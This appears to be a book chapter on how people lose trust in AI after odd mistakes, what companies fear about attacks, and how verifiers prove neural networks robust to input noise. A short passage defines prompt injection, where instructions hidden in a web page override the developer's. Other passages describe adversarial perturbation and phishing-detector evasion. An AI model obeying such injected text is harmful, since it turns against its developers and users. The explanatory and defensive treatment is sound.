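In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) ran a field experiment measuring trust among 905 current or expecting parents. Participants read real exchanges in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, and half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated equally useless. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might make a humanlike mistake by explaining where in the car to install one, or a stranger mistake by discussing baby food.

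The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the others. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group, and 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3%. The last comparison is fragile because so few people used the chatbot, but the loss of trust is the best evidence that the type of mistake matters even when it does the user little immediate harm.

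Anthis and colleagues did not find this effect on use. Participants who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw it fail on the most complex bid 25 cents, a difference that chance could explain. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones. Perhaps a simple diagram with a mistake is less baffling than advice about baby food in reply to a question about car seats. People may also have become used to AI systems that fail at easy things.

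### Why an easy mistake counts for more

A mistake that no person would make suggests that the system does not use the features its user assumed. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 90% chance that a car's sign detector reads signs by shape and lettering, as people do, and a 10% chance that it relies on other cues. Suppose also that a detector that uses shape and lettering misreads one clean sign in 1,000 and one muddy sign in five, while a detector that relies on other cues misreads one in ten of either. If the driver sees the detector misread a clean sign, the chance that it relies on other cues rises from 10% to about 92%, but if the misread sign is muddy, that chance falls to about 5%.

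The driver now sees it misread a clean sign. The odds that it uses shape and lettering become:

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.09

This is a probability of about 8%. A misread muddy sign would have given odds of (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 18, or about 95%, which is slightly higher than before. A single mistake therefore changes the driver's mind about how the detector works if the sign was easy to read, but not if it was hard.

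The detector's record on familiar roads is then a poorer guide to its performance on new ones, just as the test score of the chest-scan network described earlier could be a poor guide to its performance on scans from other machines.

The conclusion that the detector uses unfamiliar cues is often right, as the experiments on hidden patterns in the previous section suggest, but it doesn't follow that the system is bad at its job. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its mistakes had no relation to how hard people found the problems. Participants who saw it fail an easy problem still lowered their expectations more than those who saw it fail a hard one. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people also expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated,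 even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

The same habit can produce too much trust, because people expect an AI that solves hard problems to solve easy ones too. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants repeatedly assigned problems to either a person or an AI system that was better only at the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who divided the work correctly rose from 55% to 73%. Reminding people that a system is opaque can therefore help them judge when to rely on it.

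### Experiments with adversarial images

Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested how people respond to a network under attack. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of a network that was normally 96% accurate. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw the network's answer, then made a final choice. The researchers used projected gradient descent to make the network fail on five of the first 16 photographs. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others they picked photographs of birds that people were confident they could identify.

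The researchers then stopped the attacks and measured how often participants agreed with the network on ten more photographs, all classified correctly. Those who had seen it fail on easy birds agreed with it less often, although the difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people. Their stated trust was also lower, but chance could explain that. It made no clear difference whether the network's wrong answer was a random species or the least similar one.

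Every participant saw attacked photographs, so the experiment cannot show whether an adversarial error reduces trust more than an ordinary one. The participants probably couldn't tell the difference, because an untouched photograph of a bird with the wrong name beside it would have looked much the same. Some adversarial errors do not look like errors to people. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people shown adversarial images agreed with 22% of the networks' labels.

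Adversarial errors might do extra damage to trust because networks often make them with high confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people who worked with an overconfident AI changed their general trust in it more after a wrong answer (a modeled rate of 0.46) than after a right one (0.29). The extra damage would occur only where users can see how confident the network is.

A direct test would show people a photograph and a barely altered copy, let them watch the model's answer change, and compare their loss of trust with that of people who saw the same number of ordinary errors. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in adversarial attacks, points out that researchers usually judge an attack only by whether it changes the model's prediction. The lack of a direct test is the weakest part of the claim that sensitivity to noise causes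 distrust. Existing experiments make it plausible that people would react badly to seeing a tiny alteration change a model's answer, but few people outside research have ever watched this happen.

Many people also encounter AI through a professional, who may take the blame for a failure. In the experiment reported in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), an expert's failure reduced trust in the expert on all three measures, while its effects on trust in the AI were not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed.

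Explaining why a program makes mistakes can limit the loss of trust they cause. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes a 2003 study in which people used a program that supposedly found camouflaged soldiers in photographs. They began to distrust it as soon as they thought it was making errors, unless someone had explained why it made them. Nobody can give users that explanation when a model is opaque, so its visible failures may harm trust more.

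### What companies fear

Companies were reluctant to use algorithms even before deep learning. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. Modern companies employ people who know about adversarial attacks, so their fears might be a better test of whether fragility causes distrust.

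Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). When asked which attack would harm them most, the organisations most often chose data poisoning (tampering with the training data), followed by model theft. Very few chose adversarial examples. Their low concern about adversarial examples did not come from having solved the problem, since 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

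Some staff may not have had adversarial examples in mind. In *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Lukas Bieringer, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and found that they often confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. Grosse and colleagues then surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). Respondents' worries included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias, and their prior knowledge of the subject affected how serious they thought the threat was. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse's team concluded that academic studies often give attackers more access to a system than they would have in practice.

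Chatbots have moved attention further from pixel noise. OWASP, a software security non-profit, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. In prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that override the developer's, for example by hiding them in a web page the model reads. Disclosure of sensitive information comes second and poisoning fourth. The list has no separate entry for adversarial perturbations, although it mentions strings of apparently meaningless characters as one way to carry out prompt injection. The list reflects experts' judgement about language models, and one for cameras or medical scanners would probably look different.

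The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that data leaks had become the leading security concern about generative AI, chosen by about a third of respondents. "Adversarial capabilities" had led the previous year, but in that survey the term refers to criminals using AI to improve attacks such as phishing, so its ranking is not evidence that companies fear adversarial examples.

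The breaches companies report also point to more familiar weaknesses. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers organisations that had suffered a breach, 13% of which reported one involving their AI models or applications. Of these, 97% lacked proper controls on who could use the AI systems, and the most common incidents began with compromised apps, plug-ins or other outside components. IBM sells security products, and a company may never notice that someone has fooled its classifier, so the report cannot show how rare such attacks are.

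Firms that run malware or phishing filters face opponents who alter inputs to escape detection. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial machine-learning detector. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and did not need carefully optimised perturbations. These firms have good reason to worry about fragile models, but they may still use them because they would otherwise let more phishing through. None of these surveys included a question on whether companies had rejected a model for fear of altered inputs.

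## How a verifier proves that a network withstands noise

When formal verification succeeds, it proves that no change to the input within a stated range alters the network's answer. Attacking the network cannot prove this, because a better attack might find a failure that earlier ones missed.

### From one input to a whole set

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that even a thorough attack can miss a failure. They took an image of a handwritten 8 and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1. Projected gradient descent, the iterated attack described earlier, ran for 200 steps with ten random restarts and found nothing that changed the network's answer. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the digit as a 2.

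No computer could carry out such a search by running the network on every permitted image. A digit from this collection has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel can only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions of the image, or about 10³⁷⁴. A proof has to cover all of these versions at once, whereas a test checks only one, so a proof needs an exact statement of the set of images and of the property.

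Suppose that a network gives each label i a score fᵢ(x) and outputs the label with the highest score. If it outputs c for the image x₀, it is locally robust there for a distance ε when:

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every label j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, which is an x within the permitted distance for which some other label scores at least as high as c. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that these tools normally report "SAT" (satisfiable) when they find a counterexample and "UNSAT" when they prove that none exists, so "UNSAT" is the desired result. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, which is not enough to confirm an "UNSAT" result because that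 requires a proof.

A verifier needs all of the network's parameters, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 pieces of research on verification. Outsiders therefore cannot use these methods on a model whose parameters are secret. But nobody has to understand what the parameters mean, so a verifier can prove how a network behaves without making it less opaque. The survey adds that the result is only a yes or no. A no does not show whether one permitted input in a billion would fail or half of them.

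### Proving that an aircraft gets the right advice

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense. Ideally, a classifier would label every image as a person would, but nobody can write that requirement as a formula. Local robustness is a partial substitute. When a network's inputs are physical measurements, engineers can specify its behavior more directly.

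The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified an early prototype in *Reluplex* (2017). The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might have been too large for approved aircraft hardware. To replace the table, developers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

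Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the aircraft's own speed and the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading, and speed. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

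Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between two they had tried. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties that cover continuous ranges of situations. One covers situations where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. The network must not answer "clear of conflict" anywhere in that range. Unlike local robustness, this property doesn't start from a particular input, and it states which answer would be wrong.

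| Situation and required output | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| 3. Aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| 4. Slower aircraft ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
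| 5. Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9. Aircraft nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
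| 10. Aircraft far away, after a previous turn: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so property 2 had specified something that the system did not need to do.

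A specification can also leave out what people care about most. None of the ten properties states that two aircraft will avoid a collision if they follow the networks' advice. Katz and colleagues left that for later work because proving it would require a model of how the aircraft move, in addition to the networks.

### Interval bounds

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how verifiers find proofs:

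f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), for x from −1 to 1

The task is to prove that f(x) never exceeds 0.5. In fact, f(x) is always 0, because it equals 2x − 2x when x is positive, and both neurons output 0 when x is negative. A person can see this at a glance, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works on networks with thousands of neurons.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest such procedure. Instead of passing a single number through each neuron, the verifier passes a range that is certain to contain the true value. For a layer's weighted sums, it describes the incoming ranges by their midpoints μ and half-widths r, and computes:

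μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

Here W holds the layer's weights, b its biases, and |W| the weights without their minus signs. The new ranges run from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier can apply the ReLU to both ends of a range. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example, the two neurons receive ranges of −1 to 1 and −2 to 2, and the ReLUs turn these into 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. The output then has a midpoint of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and a half-width of 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The verifier has proved that f(x) is at most 2, but not that it stays within the limit of 0.5. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's highest output, which requires x = 1, with the second neuron's lowest output, which requires x to be 0 or less.

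These errors can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks between two graphics processors, which forced them to use interval bounds for some neurons instead of a tighter method. The lower bound on the output barely changed for a network with two layers, but it moved by 5.64 for one with four layers and by 792 for one with six.

Interval bounds are nevertheless sound, meaning that the verifier never reports a false property as proved. They are not complete, meaning that the verifier cannot always settle the question, even with unlimited time. For the edge detector from the first section, given its dark-to-light input, interval bounds at ε = 0.05 guarantee that "edge" leads "no edge" by at least 0.1, which is enough for a proof. At ε = 0.06, the true lead never falls below 0.26, but interval bounds guarantee only −0.28, so the verifier has to report "unknown" even though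 the network is robust.

### Linear bounds

Interval bounds don't account for different neurons depending on the same input. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, accounts for this by bounding each neuron's output between two straight lines.

Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is 0 or more, the ReLU always outputs z, and if u is 0 or less, it always outputs 0, so there is nothing to approximate. Otherwise the neuron is "unstable", because it may be on or off depending on the input. The verifier then uses:

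λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through 0 with slope λ. Working backwards from the output, the verifier replaces each neuron with one of its lines until only the network's input is left. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where a neuron has a positive effect and the lower line where it has a negative one.

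In the example, the first neuron satisfies ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and the second satisfies ReLU(2x) ≥ 2λx. Together they give:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − 2λx = 1 + (1 − 2λ)x

The largest value of the right-hand side, for x from −1 to 1, is 1 + |1 − 2λ|. CROWN sets λ to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The second neuron's range is −2 to 2, so CROWN uses λ = 1 and gets a bound of 2, no better than before. The slope that minimises this area for one neuron does not always give the tightest bound on the network's output.

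An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, much as weights are trained. If it starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 0.125, λ goes to 0.25 and then 0.5, and the bound falls from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, so the verifier can stop at any point and still be sound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a version that starts with rough intervals for every layer, then repeatedly recalculates the bounds and adjusts the slopes of all the unstable neurons. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) reports that 20 such adjustments greatly increased the number of properties proved, more so for digits than for small photographs.

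For f(x), the best slope gives a bound of 1, still above 0.5, and no other choice of lines would lower it. At x = 0, the upper line allows the first neuron to output 1/2 while the lower line allows the second to output 0, so the verifier cannot rule out a total of 1. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a quick, greedy way to solve an optimisation problem called a linear program. Even an exact solution of that program would give 1 here, because each neuron can still vary separately within its own lines.

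Linear bounds do much better on the edge detector. At ε = 0.06, all six of its hidden neurons are stable, so the verifier does not need to approximate any of them and finds the true minimum lead of 0.26.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can finish the proof for f(x) by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and f(x) = 2x − 2x = 0. If x < 0, both are off and f(x) is again 0. Both values are below 0.5, so the proof is complete.

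In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier chooses an unstable neuron and creates one branch in which the neuron is on and another in which it is off. It then calculates bounds for each branch. If a bound proves the property on a branch, the verifier is finished with that branch. Otherwise, it splits another unstable neuron there. The method is complete because, once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is an ordinary weighted sum on each branch and the verifier can find its exact maximum.

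A branch's condition may involve several inputs at once, which makes it hard to use in a linear bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and a branch on which x − y ≥ 0. If the verifier's upper bound for this branch is 1 + y − x, its maximum over all permitted inputs is 3, at x = −1 and y = 1, which is not on the branch. The verifier can add β(x − y) for any β ≥ 0. This term is never negative on the branch, so the sum is still an upper bound there, and with β = 1 it equals 1.

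Earlier verifiers passed these conditions to a linear-programming solver for every branch. Wang and colleagues' method instead tunes β together with the slopes and processes many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. This made it up to about 1,000 times faster than those verifiers. A user can stop it early and keep the bounds found so far, which are sound but may not settle the question.

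A verifier that is sound in theory can be unsound when run as a program, because computers round numbers and the errors can build up over millions of steps. Katz and colleagues' program measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that changed a network's answer in regions where a complete verifier had certified it as robust.

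### Why exact answers can take so long

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n unstable neurons may require 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method always solves such problems quickly. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists think none exists.

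The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, one ReLU can check it:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

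This gives y = 1 if at least one part is true and y = 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of the y values for all n clauses, which reaches n only if the inputs satisfy every clause. A verifier that could always quickly prove or disprove "the output stays below n" could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

The inputs to a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof must exclude those values. It can do so by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues used also allows values such as 0.5. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a corrected proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), so the conclusion still holds.

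In the worst case, one more neuron can double the running time. Most problems are easier than that. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of an ACAS Xu network's neurons, because the tighter bounds then showed that the rest were stable. Even so, property 6 took about 50 hours on a single network.

Proof time depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network, because a wider range of inputs leaves more neurons unstable. For one ACAS Xu input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 and about four hours at ε = 0.1.

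NP-completeness does not limit incomplete methods in the same way, because they can return "unknown". CROWN's running time for a network of m layers with n neurons each grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width of every layer makes it take about eight times as long. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. Memory can be a tighter limit than running time. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of one layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds.

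### Training a network to be provable

Fast methods may prove very little about a network that its developers did not design for verification. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN could guarantee an average distance of 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step. The usual test distance for these photographs, 8/255, is more than 18 times as large. The guarantee also covered only one randomly chosen wrong label per image.

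Developers can instead train a network so that a verifier's bounds will be tight, which researchers call certified training. Adversarial training uses the worst change that an attack can find, whereas certified training uses an upper limit on the damage that any permitted change could do. Gowal and colleagues calculate this limit with interval bounds and minimise:

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

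In this formula, y is the correct label, z is the set of scores for the original image and ℓ is the usual training loss. The worst-case scores ẑ combine the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. The number κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provability.

For the edge detector at ε = 0.06, the ordinary lead of "edge" is 2, but interval bounds give a worst-case lead of −0.28. The usual loss for two labels, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is about 0.13 for the ordinary lead and 0.84 for the worst-case lead. With κ = 1/2, L is about 0.48. Most of that comes from the worst-case loss, so the next training step would mainly adjust the weights to increase the worst-case lead.

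Training on the worst case from the start tends to fail. Gowal and colleagues begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target. Interval bounds take little enough computation that a developer can recalculate them at every step.

Training with interval bounds can work even though they are the loosest available, because the network can change to suit them. The example f(x) depends on two neurons that cancel each other out, and interval bounds do not account for the cancellation. If both output weights were 0, the output would be the same for every x, and the interval bound would be exactly 0. Certified training favours networks of this simpler kind. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to raise the best certified accuracy for a single network from about 22% to 32%, beating a method that used tighter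 bounds. They measured this with a complete verifier and counted any image it could not decide within the time limit as a failure.

Like adversarial training, certified training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, because constraining the network's worst-case scores makes it less able to fit the training data.

### Randomised smoothing

All the methods described so far calculate bounds from a network's weights. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) develops a method that needs only the labels the network outputs. The method uses the network to build a new model, called the smoothed model. The smoothed model adds random noise to many copies of an image, uses the original network to label each copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise for each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution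 with standard deviation σ.

Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed model's answer cannot change for any input within this radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

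The formula works because moving an image slightly also moves its cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the two clouds mostly overlap. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, p_A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and p_B can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.16 leaves the first label with at least 74% of the vote and the second with at most 26%. At 0.32 both could reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

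Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, not the largest single change. Within a radius of 0.32, an attacker can change one value by up to 0.32, or change all 150,528 values of a typical colour photograph equally by at most about 0.0008 each, a fifth of one brightness step.

Random noise can rule out failures that an attacker could find, even though it rarely reveals them. One reason is that the noise here, with σ = 0.25, is about 64 times larger than the random changes of 1/255 that barely affected the cat and dog classifier in an earlier section. For a photograph with a score of 1, this noise typically shifts the score by 0.97, and the answer changes in about 15% of the copies. The formula turns those votes into a radius of 0.26, which is exactly the distance to the nearest image that the classifier would label differently.

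The match is exact because that classifier is a weighted sum. A deep network may still have adversarial examples within the radius, but the smoothed model withstands them because the other noisy copies outvote them. The guarantee therefore covers only the smoothed model, and a company that ran the original network on its own to save time would have no guarantee.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious estimate of p_A that would be too high at most 0.1% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds with 99.9% confidence, and up to ten of every 10,000 images should be expected to have an unjustified radius. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the method could guarantee a radius of only about 0.95 with σ = 0.25.

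Smoothing works with a network of any size or design, because the verifier uses only the network's outputs. However, the developer has to run the network many times for every answer, and usually has to train it on noisy images first. A larger σ can give a larger radius, but it also obscures more of the image, so the smoothed model makes more mistakes.

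## How far the proofs reach

By 2026, verifiers needed only seconds to settle some questions about small networks that had once taken days, but nobody had published a comparable proof for a large chatbot. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is the best record of what verifiers can do.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered 13 verifiers. Eight teams had entered the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points and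 a wrong one loses 150. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost, then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each set of problems gets 100. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets.

| Verifier | Score out of 2,400 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
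| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, combines linear bounds and adjustable slopes with branch and bound. Vibecheck was new. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI program that writes software. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that tries projected gradient descent, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them works. It still settled almost half of the problems, mostly by finding counterexamples, so the winners' totals include many easy cases.

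Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Three verifiers settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 50 hours for one of the properties. Faster hardware explains part of the difference, but better bounds and branching also explain much of it.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

The largest image classifier in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Some of these properties let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. A large network can be fairly easy to verify if few of its inputs vary, because most of its neurons then stay on or stay off.

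Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are much harder to verify. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, in two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, made them small and replaced one of their usual components because full-sized versions are so difficult to verify. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Each problem was to prove that changing an image's colour values by at most 1/255 each would not change its classification. The team had removed images for which this was very easy to prove or a counterexample was known. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 problems.

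By comparison, Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 14 million times as many as the competition's transformers. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of these for any one token, but a verifier would have to account for every part of the network that a permitted input could activate.

Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined an existing image classifier with a program that removes noise. The smoothed model classified 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a guarantee for changes of up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical photograph, moves each colour value by about a third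 of one brightness step.

### The price of being provable

Certified training makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. For a set of hard problems in the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent form of certified training. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

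| Test set | ε | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
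| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lets each of a photograph's 3,072 values vary over a range four times as wide. The wider range contains more images that could change the network's answer, and it loosens the verifier's bounds by leaving more neurons unstable. Certified training counters both effects by making the network less sensitive to its input, but this also makes it less sensitive to the differences between cats and dogs, so it makes more mistakes even on unaltered images.

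The undecided cases matter because certified accuracy counts them as failures. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network could be robust on anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% of images, and the narrower one on 66.04% to 72.62%. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but nobody knows which is more robust. At 8/255, the undecided cases make little difference. For about 20% of the images, the standard network classifies the original correctly, but the verifier found an altered version that it gets wrong. Training for the larger ε probably makes the networks so simple that few cases are hard to decide. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN spent the equivalent of 35 days on 2,994 images without reaching an answer.

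In 2018, Gowal and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of about 32% at ε = 8/255, so the standard network's 35.49% is a gain of only about 3.5 points in eight years. The best adversarially trained network described earlier gets 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right and 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same ε. A better attack could lower the 75.28%, whereas the 35.49% is a guaranteed minimum if the verifier is correct. To get proof, a company would have to accept a network that is wrong on about 43% of ordinary images instead of 6%, which few companies would do for a product that people use every day.

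### Memory and attention

Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify memory as the practical limit on verification. Standard verifiers have to fit the weights and the numbers that define the bounds on a single processor. At four bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would need about 4,000 gigabytes, while the graphics processor that most teams used in the competition has 24. Splitting a network between processors eases this limit but does not tighten the bounds.

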